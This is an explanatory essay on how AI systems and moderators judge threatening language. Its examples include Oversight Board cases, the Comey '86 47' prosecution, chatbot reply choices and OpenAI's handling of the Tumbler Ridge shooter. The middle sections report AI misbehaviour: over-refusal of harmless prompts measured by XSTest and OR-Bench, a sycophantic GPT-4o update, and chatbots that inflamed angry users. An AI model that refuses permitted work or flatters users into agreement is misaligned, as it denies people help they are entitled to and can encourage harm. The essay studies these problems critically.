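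Justice Sotomayor worried in *Counterman* that jurors would judge angry speech by the norms they know. A biased classifier can repeat that mistake across millions of messages, and the person who wrote a message usually has no chance to explain it before the software flags it.

Moderation tools can miss abuse in one language and wrongly flag harmless text in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A cut-off of 0.7 would remove the English comment but not the Hindi one. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. These studies measured toxicity or offensiveness, so the gaps for threats could be larger or smaller. A company could measure those gaps and publish its false-positive and false-negative rates for each language and major dialect it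 serves, since a single overall figure would hide the differences.

### Teaching a model the difference

Matched pairs, which repeat an alarming sentence and change only the context, are a promising kind of training data. "I'm going to kill him. He ate my lasagne again" would get the label "harmless", and "I'm going to kill him. He leaves work at six and walks home alone" the label "possible threat". A model cannot get both right by reacting to "kill", because the word appears in both. Other pairs would keep a mild sentence and change the speaker's history. "I'm coming round tonight to finish this" is probably harmless from a man with papers to sign, but may be a threat from a man who attacked his business partner last week. A third set could put one joke into two dialects and require the same label for both.

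Researchers do not seem to have published such a collection for threats, but they have studied a related problem. In a 2024 paper that Zhang, Peng and Loftin cite, Gligorić and colleagues found that software often censors people who quote hateful words to criticise them, and that teaching it to distinguish quoting the words from using them helps. Zhang, Peng and Loftin's test instead keeps the whole text the same and changes the question. They used it to measure models, not to train them.

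Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so developers would probably have a language model write most of them. Tan and colleagues used models to rewrite messages for different settings, such as a chat with a counsellor or a search box, instructing them to keep the level of risk the same. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that the level of risk had changed in about 10% of the rewrites. A training set with that many errors could teach a model that some real threats are jokes, so people would need to check the pairs.

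Giving the model the whole conversation has been tested more, though again mostly on other kinds of harm. *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (2026) describes a detector for implied attacks that reads the surrounding comments as well as the target comment. The most direct comparison comes from the violent-video study, in which Mokhtari and colleagues gave a language model everything their software had noted about a clip in one chronological text. The model reached an F1 score of 0.967, compared with 0.935 when it had to look up pieces of the same information with search tools. When searching, it sometimes stopped before reaching the violent part, and false detections of weapons misled it more often because it read them without the descriptions around them. A classifier that searches a long chat for "kill" and reads only the matching lines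 could fail in the same way.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that classifiers consider who is speaking, whom they are speaking to and what came before, and report when that information is missing. They acknowledge the drawback that whoever runs the classifier has to hold more personal data. A chatbot company already has the conversation, but it often doesn't know the user's relationship to the person they say they want to kill.

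Labels can also record disagreement. If three of five people call a message a threat, most datasets store "threat" and discard the other two votes, so a model trained on them learns to treat that message the same as a unanimous one. Storing the split would let a company handle a 3–2 message more gently than a 5–0 one, for instance by having the chatbot ask a question before anyone restricts the account. It would also show whether the votes divide by labellers' dialect or background. If they do, collecting more votes from the same kind of labeller would not help.

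For a study on self-harm, Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians and three peer-support workers to label the same 30 messages for what the writer meant, why he wrote it and how to respond. On average, when two people from the same profession labelled a message, both chose only about half of the labels that either one used. The researchers then built an automated profile of each person's judgements and scored AI systems against each profile separately. Replies from one recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, fully met the standard between 65% and 91% of the time, depending on which peer-support worker's profile they used. Part of that gap arose because some profiles required more of a reply than others. The profiles also only partly preserved the original disagreements, and they were based on just 30 messages. Even so, a single average would have hidden a difference of 26 percentage points between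 the scores from profiles of people who do the same job.

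## How should a system judge threatening words written by someone other than the user?

Much of the threatening language an AI system reads is third-party speech, which the user quotes, forwards or asks the system to judge. The writer isn't in the conversation to explain what they meant.

Suppose Leah pastes a text from her former husband into a chatbot: "Saturday is the last time you keep my son from me." She asks whether she should worry. The text doesn't show his tone, whether he has ever hurt her, what she wrote to him just before, or what is due to happen on Saturday. Leah knows most of this, so the chatbot can ask her. She would also suffer most from a mistake. If the chatbot wrongly reassures her, she may open the door to a man who means to hurt her. If it wrongly alarms her, she may lose sleep or wreck a custody arrangement that was working, and the police may visit him over a message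 about a court date.

A classifier that ignores who wrote the text can also wrongly flag Leah's account. It should label the conversation as containing a possible threat against the user.

A model that moderates posts for a platform has less information. It may be given the thread, but it is seldom told who the readers are or how people in that place use the phrase, and it can't question the author. If it is wrong, the author loses a post or an account, or the target keeps receiving threats.

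An investigator may ask a model what a phrase means without saying who used it or why it matters. The model can describe how people generally use the phrase, but not what one speaker meant by it. A bad answer would mainly hurt the suspect, who may not learn for months that anyone asked.

### Slogans, insults and lyrics

Some of the best-documented decisions about strangers' violent words concern posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which Meta owns. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta funds, can overrule the company on individual posts. In several cases it has found that Meta read violent words too literally.

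One case began in July 2022 with a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, his beard forming a fist around a blindfolded woman in chains. The caption said "marg bar" both the government and Khamenei. The Persian phrase literally means "death to", but protesters often use it to mean "down with". Meta removed the post under its rule on violence and incitement. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post as newsworthy but still held that it broke the rule.

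In January 2023 the Board decided that the post had never broken the rule, because in the context of the Iranian protests the slogan was political rhetoric and not a credible threat. This reasoning protects more people than Meta's newsworthiness exception, which covered only one post, because it applies to everyone who uses the slogan the same way.

The Board's reading of "marg bar" depended on whom the phrase was aimed at. It distinguished Khamenei from the novelist Salman Rushdie. Khamenei's predecessor had called for Rushdie's killing in 1989, and a man stabbed Rushdie on stage in August 2022. A model that had learned only that "marg bar" means "down with" would misjudge the phrase when it was aimed at Rushdie.

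A similar problem arose in January 2024, when a Threads user replied in Japanese to a post about a political fundraising scandal. The user called Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a tax evader and added "shine", which means "die" or "drop dead". Meta removed the reply and rejected the user's appeal, but reversed its decision after the Oversight Board selected the case. In September 2024, the Board found that the user was expressing contempt for a politician and that the words were not a credible threat.

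Meta had reason to be careful, because a gunman had killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister, in 2022, and a man had thrown a homemade bomb near Kishida in 2023. The company's rules were therefore stricter about calls for the death of "high-risk persons", a category that includes heads of state. But heads of state are also the people whom angry citizens most often tell to drop dead, so reading such words literally leads to the most mistakes under this stricter rule. A literal reading probably also does little to prevent attacks, since the attackers whom Fein and Vossekuil studied had not sent their targets direct threats.

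The Board asked Meta to explain publicly who counts as a high-risk person. It also wanted reviewers to leave up posts that use such phrases casually to express disdain in the local language and setting. In its published policy as of 2025, Meta said it tries to consider language and context to separate casual statements from credible threats. The policy also allowed people to share a threat to condemn it or raise awareness of it, so Leah could post her former husband's message and ask friends what they made of it.

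For coded threats, the same policy required two kinds of evidence. The post itself had to contain a sign of a threat, such as a reference to past violence or a threatening call to action. Something outside the post, such as local expertise or a report from the target, also had to support that reading. This is a sensible structure for an AI system too, because it requires the system to identify which kind of evidence it has. Its weakness is that the outside evidence may be only somebody's opinion.

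In January 2022 an Instagram account that promoted British music posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap in which performers often boast about violence and taunt rivals. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, asked Meta to review posts containing the track, saying that it referred to a 2017 shooting and could lead to retaliation. Meta accepted that the lyrics contained a veiled threat. Its reviewers removed the clip and 52 other posts, and its automated systems removed the track another 112 times.

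The Board overturned the decision in November 2022. It found too little evidence of a credible threat and said Meta should have given more weight to the track being art. It also learned from the police that, between June 2021 and May 2022, the force had made 286 requests for social media and streaming companies to review or remove music. All of them concerned drill, and 255 led to removals.

The police may have known something about the 2017 shooting that a moderator in another country could not have learned from the lyrics. But to judge for itself, Meta needed the facts behind the warning, such as who the lyrics were aimed at and whether earlier tracks had led to attacks. A police force that complains only about drill is also a poor guide to whether drill is more threatening than other music. The risk resembles the one with classifiers and African American English, since London's drill artists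 are mostly young and Black. Once Meta had accepted one reading, software applied it to copies that nobody had reviewed in context.

### The seashell photograph

The prosecution of James Comey over seashells that read "86 47" also depends on what a short phrase means, and Comey says somebody else wrote it. He posted a photograph of the shells on May 15, 2025, while on holiday in North Carolina, with the caption "cool shell formation on my beach walk", and deleted the post within hours. ABC News' *James Comey files motion seeking dismissal of seashell indictment* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, he then told the local police chief about the controversy. He also agreed to an interview with the Secret Service.

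After an 11-month investigation, a grand jury indicted him on April 28, 2026, on two felony counts, one for threatening the president and one for transmitting a threat across state lines. He could face up to ten years in prison, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that considers the case absurd.

The dispute is over "86", since everyone agrees that "47" refers to Trump. "86" has long meant to "get rid of" or "eject", according to the Associated Press's *Former FBI Director explains “86 47” seashells post* (2026). Techdirt, a technology blog that is scathing about the prosecution, adds that restaurants use it for a dish that is off the menu and bars for a customer they have cut off or thrown out. Prosecutors say it is also known slang for murder. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster has acknowledged that some people use it to mean "kill", but leaves that sense out of its dictionary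 because it is too recent and too rare.

Someone who reads "86" as "kill" still has to decide whether "86 47" is a wish, a call for somebody to do it, or a statement that the speaker intends to. Two numbers on a beach are very little evidence of which was meant. Only a statement of intent would be a true threat, and a call for others to act would have to meet the stricter test for incitement.

Comey's lawyers moved to dismiss the indictment on July 27, 2026. They called "86 47" a well-known slogan and said no reasonable person would take it as a serious expression of intent to commit violence. According to NBC Palm Springs' *James Comey Seeks Dismissal of '86 47' Case* (2026), they added that even if read as violent, it would be political hyperbole, the ground on which Watts won his case over a remark about President Johnson.

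They also objected that the government was prosecuting Comey for "publishing another person's statement of political opposition". That helps him, because people photograph slogans for many reasons, but it isn't a complete answer. A man who finds a threatening note and posts it through his neighbour's letterbox has made the threat his own, whoever wrote it. The caption "Cool shell formation" might express approval of either the message or the arrangement of the shells.

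Under *Virginia v. Black*, a threat can be criminal even if the speaker never means to carry it out. One defence argument, as ABC News summarises it, is that prosecutors have no evidence that Comey intended to engage in violence, which seems to require more proof than the law does. Comey's claim that the violent meaning never occurred to him is more useful to the defence, because prosecutors have to prove that he understood the post as a threat.

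### What investigators asked, and whom

Investigators had trouble confirming the violent meaning of "86", according to documents the defence filed in late July. The Washington Post report *Feds relied on accounts from famed mobster, TV actress* (Roebuck, 2026) covers those filings and describes whom the investigators consulted.

One was Salvatore "Sammy the Bull" Gravano, a former member of the Gambino crime family who became a government witness. Agents hoped he would confirm that "86" was well-known mafia slang. He told them that "a gangster would never use that term", though he thought that Comey, who had prosecuted mobsters, had probably heard it used with violent connotations. *Were the seashells wearing a wire?* (Bellamy, 2026) relays a Fox News report that Gravano said Comey "had to know" what the term meant but didn't remember discussing it with Comey. The same report said that an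 FBI review of files from a Gambino case found no references to "86". John Gleeson, a former judge who had prosecuted the mafia in New York, said in an affidavit for the defence that the mafia theory was "preposterous".

Agents also asked an AI tool. Comey's lawyers say the agents hoped it would support the claim that "86" was mafia slang, but that it described the theory as an "urban legend". Roebuck doesn't name the tool or give the wording of the prompts. The account also comes from the defence, which had every reason to present the answer as a setback for the government. But if the account is accurate, the answer undercut the government's case, whereas Techdirt lists AI prompts among the things the government relied on to press it.

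The wording of the prompts would matter a great deal. "Is '86' mafia slang for murder?" is a leading question about the history of a word. "What might '86 47' mean in a photograph posted in May 2025?" would have been more relevant and harder to answer with a yes or no. Even if "urban legend" is the correct answer to the first question, the word may have picked up a violent sense outside the mafia.

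A confident "yes" from the tool would have been no better as evidence. After May 2025, people wrote a great deal about whether "86" means "kill". A language model trained on those articles, or searching the web for them, could present the accusation against Comey as evidence of what the phrase meant before he was accused.

A human witness seems to have been influenced in much the same way. Agents interviewed an estranged former associate of Comey, identified in the filings as "Person-1", who said she hoped he would go to jail. Even so, she told them she hadn't initially found the post threatening. She knew "86" as restaurant slang, and began to think the post could be a call for violence only after hearing Rudy Giuliani, formerly Trump's lawyer, discuss the mafia meaning on a podcast. If the test is how a reasonable person would have understood the photograph, her first reaction is much better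 evidence than her second, especially as she disliked Comey.

The defence also alleges that the FBI's search warrant applications left out its failed attempts to confirm the violent meaning. Investigators who consult a model should therefore keep every prompt and answer in full, including answers that don't support their case, because a judge might otherwise see only the favourable ones.

In August, according to Techdirt, prosecutors quoted from a novel by Comey. If a character in the novel uses "eighty-six him" to mean murder, Comey evidently knew that sense of the word. That bears on what he understood when he posted the photograph, but it is almost no evidence of whether he wanted to threaten anyone. Similarly, describing a shooting in a drill song doesn't mean the rapper is planning one.

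### What a common phrase can show

The phrase "86 47" was already common when Comey posted his photograph. According to a defence motion cited by Reason, Amazon vendors had offered more than 200,000 products with the phrase or a variation such as "86 46", aimed at Joe Biden, or "86 45", aimed at Trump in his first term. The products prompted no federal inquiries, according to the motion. The phrase also appeared nearly 5,000 times in comments left at national parks.

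These numbers make it much more likely that an ordinary reader would take "86 47" as a slogan. Few people planning to kill a president would announce it on a mug or in a comment to a government agency. The absence of inquiries is probably stronger evidence than the counts, because it suggests that the officials who protect presidents had not been treating the phrase as a threat. Widespread use also makes Comey's account more believable, since a man who has seen a slogan on T-shirts may not think about its most violent meaning.

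The counts have limits. The Amazon figure includes several slogans and measures products offered, not sales or readers. Park comments written after the controversy began may express solidarity with Comey or defiance, so they are weaker evidence of how people understood the phrase before his post.

Frequency shows what a phrase usually means, but a threat can be an unusual use of it. If somebody posted "86 47" through the door of a Trump relative with a bullet in the envelope, the phrase's appearance on 200,000 mugs would be no defence. The Board made a similar point when it distinguished Khamenei from Rushdie. A model should therefore start from the usual meaning and look for details that suggest a different one, such as a weapon, a home address or a history of contact with the target. The published accounts of Comey's post describe nothing like this.

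No court has yet decided whether the post was a threat. In her latest reported order, on September 25, 2026, District Judge Louise Flanagan moved Comey's arraignment, the hearing at which he enters a plea, to January 2027. Weston (2026) reports in *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed* that the trial will be in February. Comey asked for February, but according to Raw Story, Flanagan will set the date after the arraignment if he pleads not guilty.

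The judge has yet to rule on four defence motions that she called "ripe for decision". In one, the defence argues that there was no true threat, and in another that the prosecution is selective and vindictive. In the other two, it seeks the grand jury records and the suppression of evidence. To grant the first, she will probably have to say how a reasonable reader would understand the phrase, but if she dismisses the case as vindictive, the phrase's meaning may never be settled.

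### What the answer should contain

A model asked about someone else's words should give the plausible readings, say which is most likely if it can, and name the facts that would change its assessment. For "86 47", it should say that the phrase is usually a slogan against Trump, that some people use "86" to mean "kill", and that the number alone can't show what a particular speaker intended. An investigator should also get dated examples from before the controversy that he can check. A platform needs the same information in a shorter form: the label, the missing fact, and a note when the decision depends on slang that a local reviewer would know better.

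The message from Leah's former husband has at least three plausible readings, so she needs more than a label. She can probably supply much of the information needed to tell those readings apart.

| What he may mean by "Saturday is the last time you keep my son from me" | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|
| He expects a new custody arrangement | A hearing or an agreement due soon; a calm exchange about dates just before |
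| He plans to keep the boy after Saturday's visit | Talk of moving away; a missing passport; an earlier late return |
| He is threatening to hurt her | Past violence or threats; following her; talk of having nothing to lose |

The chatbot should ask about the third reading first, because missing it would be the worst mistake. Some of the most important facts have nothing to do with the wording. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003), Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared women killed by a partner or former partner with other abused women in 11 US cities. The risk of being killed was higher if the man had access to a gun or had previously threatened the woman with a weapon. It was also higher if the couple had separated, especially if he had been controlling. A mild text from a man with that history therefore deserves more concern than a furious one from a man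 who has never frightened the recipient.

The chatbot should also be open about hearing only one side. Leah may have left out the message that provoked him, or misremembered it. The chatbot can reasonably ask to see the whole exchange and explain that the rest might make his text look better or worse. It shouldn't make her prove that she is frightened before it helps.

The system can give safety advice before the meaning is clear. If he is outside, or she thinks he is on his way, she should call the emergency services. Otherwise she can tell someone she trusts what he wrote, and either have a relative do Saturday's handover or hold it somewhere public. If a court order covers the visits, she should get legal advice before cancelling one, since that could count against her later. She doesn't have to answer him that evening, but she should keep the original message with its date and the sender's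 number, because a sentence pasted into a chatbot is poor evidence.

A domestic violence service can help her make a fuller plan and explain how to apply for a protective order. Before she does any of this on her phone, the chatbot should ask whether he knows her passcode or shares an account with her. If he does, he may be able to read the conversation, and she would be safer using a device he has never handled.

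## How should a model reply to a user whose words may be a threat?

Leah asked about a message someone else had sent. When the user wrote the alarming words himself, the chatbot can ask him what he meant, but he may also be the source of the danger. For example, information that would help Leah stay safe could help her former husband find her if he were the one asking.

Suppose a man types "I'm going to kill my boss" and nothing else. The table lists six possible replies, from mildest to most severe.

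| Reply | If he was exaggerating | If he has a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Take it as a figure of speech | He feels understood and carries on | The model misses a warning and may seem to approve |
| Ask what happened | He has to explain himself, which he may want to do anyway | He may reveal the plan, or he may lie |
| Voice concern and offer help | It can sound patronising, and he may stop confiding | He hears an objection, perhaps for the first time, but can ignore it |
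| Answer his questions but leave out details that would help an attack | He gets a thinner answer and may not know why | He has to find the details elsewhere |
| Refuse his requests | He loses help he should have had | He gets no help, but may leave before anything has calmed him |
| End the conversation | The company has treated him as dangerous over a joke | He gets no more help or encouragement, and no more chance to talk |

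A model can choose its tone separately from the information it gives, so it can combine several of these replies. It can sympathise with the man, ask what happened and still decline to tell him when his boss is alone in the office.

Leaving out details is often the precaution that does the least harm if the model has misjudged the user. If someone asks how office alarms work, the model can explain them in general terms without saying how to disable one. OpenAI describes the line between "safe, bounded responses" and usable steps for violence as subtle, and says it keeps refining its approach with experts.

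### Needless refusal

Early chatbots often refused harmless requests because they contained a violent word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure this problem. In its final form, it has 250 harmless prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another 200 prompts resemble the harmless ones but are dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a person. A model will refuse both kinds if it simply reacts to "kill", and may answer both if it ignores the word.

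Llama 2, which Meta released that year, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless prompts but answered many of the dangerous ones. GPT-4 struck the best balance. Röttger and colleagues thought models had become too sensitive to particular words.

A larger successor, *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote by softening harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Developers have since reduced refusals of harmless requests considerably. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model refused fewer than 1% of them in the company's own test.

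These tests mostly use single prompts whose wording makes the user's intent clear. For example, a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process is harmless whoever he is. A model could answer every *XSTest* prompt correctly and still misjudge a user who makes a dark joke about his boss and then asks an ordinary question about her.

### The companies' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies' models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

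In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. So the detailed examples in the October 2025 edition are probably still a fair guide, though OpenAI may have changed some of them.

In one of those examples, a user vents that he hates a coworker who types slowly. OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to sympathise, and classed a reply mocking the coworker as a violation. In another, a user says "I want to shoot someone" and asks for nothing. The preferred reply offers help and suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional. A bare "I can't help with that" counts as a minor fault, and asking whether the user already has a gun or wants advice on getting one is a violation. The preferred reply is kind but rather bland. It includes no question about whom the user wants to shoot or what happened, so it draws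 out nothing that would help the model choose its next reply.

OpenAI's 2025 rules required a model to refuse when a user stated a harmful purpose, even if the same information would be fine in another context. For example, the model should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, unless the user wants help building the bomb. Withholding the formula protects nobody, since it is in any school geometry book, but OpenAI reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the crime.

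The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a similar pair of examples. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants the knife to kill his sister. Claude may also address the stated intent, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user claims to have been joking. This is hard on people who really were joking, because they can't fully dispel the wariness. But if claiming to have joked always dispelled it, anyone could undo a refusal that way.

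Both rules work only after the model has decided that the user means what he says. The user with the stolen lasagne and the spare ricotta literally said he intended to commit murder, but a recipe would not help him do it. When a remark is ambiguous, a model can usefully check whether fulfilling the request would help the user carry out the threat.

OpenAI's 2025 rules told the model to assume good intentions when a request has both innocent and harmful readings, and to "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. Any liar can pass a test like "Do you intend to build the bomb?", and honest people may find it insulting. The rule still seems to allow asking the angry man "What happened with your boss?", because that question helps the model understand what he needs, and he doesn't have to give a particular answer to get help.

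In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would work best across the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are safe enough to answer even if most senders do. Nearly everyone who types "I'm going to kill my boss" is fed up with work, so a sympathetic question suits them, and it gives the rare person who means it nothing useful. Because real plans are rare, this method suits the problem better than trying to guess one stranger's intent.

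OpenAI and Anthropic treat fiction in much the same way. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed gore in artistic contexts but not step-by-step instructions for violence, whoever asked. Under Anthropic's constitution, refusing to engage with fiction is a form of excessive caution, but Claude should also consider that someone could misuse the information in a realistic crime story. A model can therefore write a frightening murder scene for a novelist, as long as a reader couldn't use it as instructions.

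Suppose the creditor from earlier asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in "Pay by Friday or I'll kill you" before he sends it. OpenAI's 2025 rules generally let the model translate or tidy text that a user supplied, even text it would not have written itself, but they still banned helping with crimes, and sending this message would be one. The model should therefore refuse to correct the message for the creditor, though it should translate it if the debtor receives it and asks what it says.

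Published rules are only a partial guide to what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter and agree with users excessively, although the Model Spec forbids such sycophancy. Sycophancy is especially risky with an angry user, because a model that agrees with everything will agree with a user who says his boss deserves to be hurt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 version of the spec either.

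### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On October 30, the day after it published the new Spec, OpenAI announced plans for ChatGPT to answer more cautiously after warning signs and to end chats fixated on violence. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the post at length, ChatGPT will end such chats automatically, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if that happens several times. The company planned to begin introducing the changes within weeks.

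OpenAI is placing stricter limits on teenagers, restricting practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. They can still ask ChatGPT for help calming a violent situation or approaching an adult they trust. Software estimates which users are under 18, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company. OpenAI has not published how often the software makes this mistake.

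A model has good reason to look beyond a single chat. A man might write "I'm going to kill her" on Monday and ask on Thursday, in a new conversation, how to get into a locked building. In a separate post, OpenAI says that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and that it trains ChatGPT to connect such signals "without overreacting in ordinary conversations".

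Whether it succeeds will depend on what counts as a warning sign, which the October post did not define. Crime novelists and historians of war probably have more violence in their recent chats than almost anyone else. A vaguer answer about poisons would make a novelist's book a little less realistic, but ending her chats and pausing her account would stop her working, even though her book puts no real person in danger.

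A worse mistake would be to end a chat with someone like Leah, who is afraid of her former husband. If she talks every night about what he might do to her, her conversations will be full of weapons, threats and injuries. Software that measures how much a user talks about violence could class her as fixated on it. The system therefore needs to work out whether a user wants the violence or fears it before ending the chat.

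### Does refusal drive people away?

A user who is refused can close the window and ask another chatbot, or stop telling anyone what he is thinking. If talking would have calmed him, the refusal has made things worse. This objection to refusing is serious because people planning violence often confide in someone or in a diary, as most of those in Fein and Vossekuil's study did, and some people now use chatbots the same way. A Florida woman arrested over messages to Claude told investigators she used it as a diary, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

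It is less clear that a chatbot would calm such people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. But those figures measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not what users did afterwards, and the work was mainly about people in distress, who may be no danger to others.

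There is better evidence that conversations with AI can change minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these were study volunteers, and discussing a theory is very different from being furious with a particular person.

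Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) pooled 154 studies and found that activities that calm the body, such as breathing exercises and meditation, reduced anger, while those that rouse it, such as jogging, did not reduce anger overall. If the same holds for conversation, keeping a furious user talking won't help by itself, and inviting him to list every grievance against his boss may keep him angry. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test showed that some chatbots have done worse than fail to calm people.

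The objection is much stronger against ending a conversation than against refusing a request, because a model can decline to help someone find a gun and still talk to him about why he wants one. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind in August 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations but told them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. OpenAI's new rule could end chats with such users.

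OpenAI's approach could still be right for some users. If someone has spent hours rehearsing an attack and the model's replies keep giving him new material, ending the chat may be better than continuing it. No published trial seems to have compared the two approaches. Until one does, it seems sensible to try changing the subject or refusing first, and to end a chat only when the conversation is making the fixation worse. The last message should still tell the user where to find a person to talk to.

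### From an angry remark to a home address

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that his boss, Helen, has cut his hours for the third time and that he's going to kill her. The model should say that this sounds infuriating and ask what happened. Giving him a crisis line number at this point would suggest that the model hadn't understood him.

Tom explains that Helen gave his shifts to her nephew, and asks for a resignation letter. The model should write it, since the letter wouldn't help him hurt her. The request is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Tom wants to leave. But many attackers had been through an upheaval like losing a job in the year before they attacked, so the model should give the request little weight.

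Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the 2026 Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help such a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. In Tom's case, it could write a short, polite letter and suggest that he wait until morning to send it.

Then Tom asks for Helen's home address. The model should decline, and it doesn't need to decide whether he was joking about killing her. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred its models from sharing private information about people, even when it is available online. In one example, the model could give a user the mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. Applying the same rule to every user protects Helen without accusing Tom of anything.

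The earlier remark does affect what else the model says. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 people who talk about their boss as Tom did has a real plan. Suppose also that a fifth of those with a plan would ask for the boss's home address, compared with one in 2,000 of everyone else. The request is then 400 times as common among people with a plan, and the chance that Tom has one rises to

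400 ÷ (400 + 99,999) ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 250. That is a large increase, but he is still very probably harmless. It justifies a question, and it would be a poor reason to end the chat.

The model could say that it can't share home addresses, offer to address the letter to Helen's office, and ask why he wanted to send it to her house. The question doesn't break OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, because no answer will get him the address. If Tom says he needs to return his keys, the model can suggest leaving them with a colleague. If he says he wants to see her face when she opens the door, the model should tell him plainly that it is worried, given what he said earlier, urge him not to go, and ask whether there is someone he can be with tonight. If he says he means to hurt her, it should refuse anything that would help him do so and direct him to a crisis line or the emergency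 services.

The case is harder if Tom already has the address and asks only for directions. The privacy rule no longer applies, and directions are normally harmless, so the model has to decide how much weight to give his remark about killing Helen. OpenAI's 2025 rule would discourage it from asking about his intentions first, which seems too strict here. Any map app will give Tom the route in seconds, so withholding it does little to protect her. The model can do more by reminding him of what he said and asking what he plans to do when he arrives.

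## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

If Tom writes that he is outside Helen's house and means to hurt her, the chatbot can urge him to leave, but someone at the company has to decide whether to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to report a user who had been describing shootings to ChatGPT. They banned her account but did not report her. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

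### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI had been watching more closely for violent users since New Year's Day 2025, when a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, an OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him, and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, guns and anonymous phones. The company then created an internal channel, AutoInvestigator, to alert staff when a user's behaviour seems to be growing more alarming.

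In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some thought real violence might follow and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Management declined because it judged that the chats did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

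Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed it. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), notes that the company then had to ask provincial officials for help contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force.

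In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of a badly injured girl had already sued for negligence. By late November OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the province.

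The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police. They also point to a time when the company locked down its offices and told the San Francisco police about a threat to its employees. A threat against people in a known building is easier to act on than a stranger's descriptions of shootings, which weakens the comparison. But it is reasonable to ask whether managers apply the same threshold when the possible victims are not their colleagues.

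The province asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the police already knew a lot about her. According to the law professor Robert Diab in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, officers had made several mental-health calls to the home, she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and police had seized guns from the home, which their lawful owner then petitioned to get back.

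It seems at least as plausible that a report would have told the police a lot as that it would have told them little. Officers who knew about the hospital stays and the guns were much better placed than OpenAI to see why several days of chat about shootings mattered. A report might have changed what they did about the guns, or it might have led to one visit, a calm conversation and no further action.

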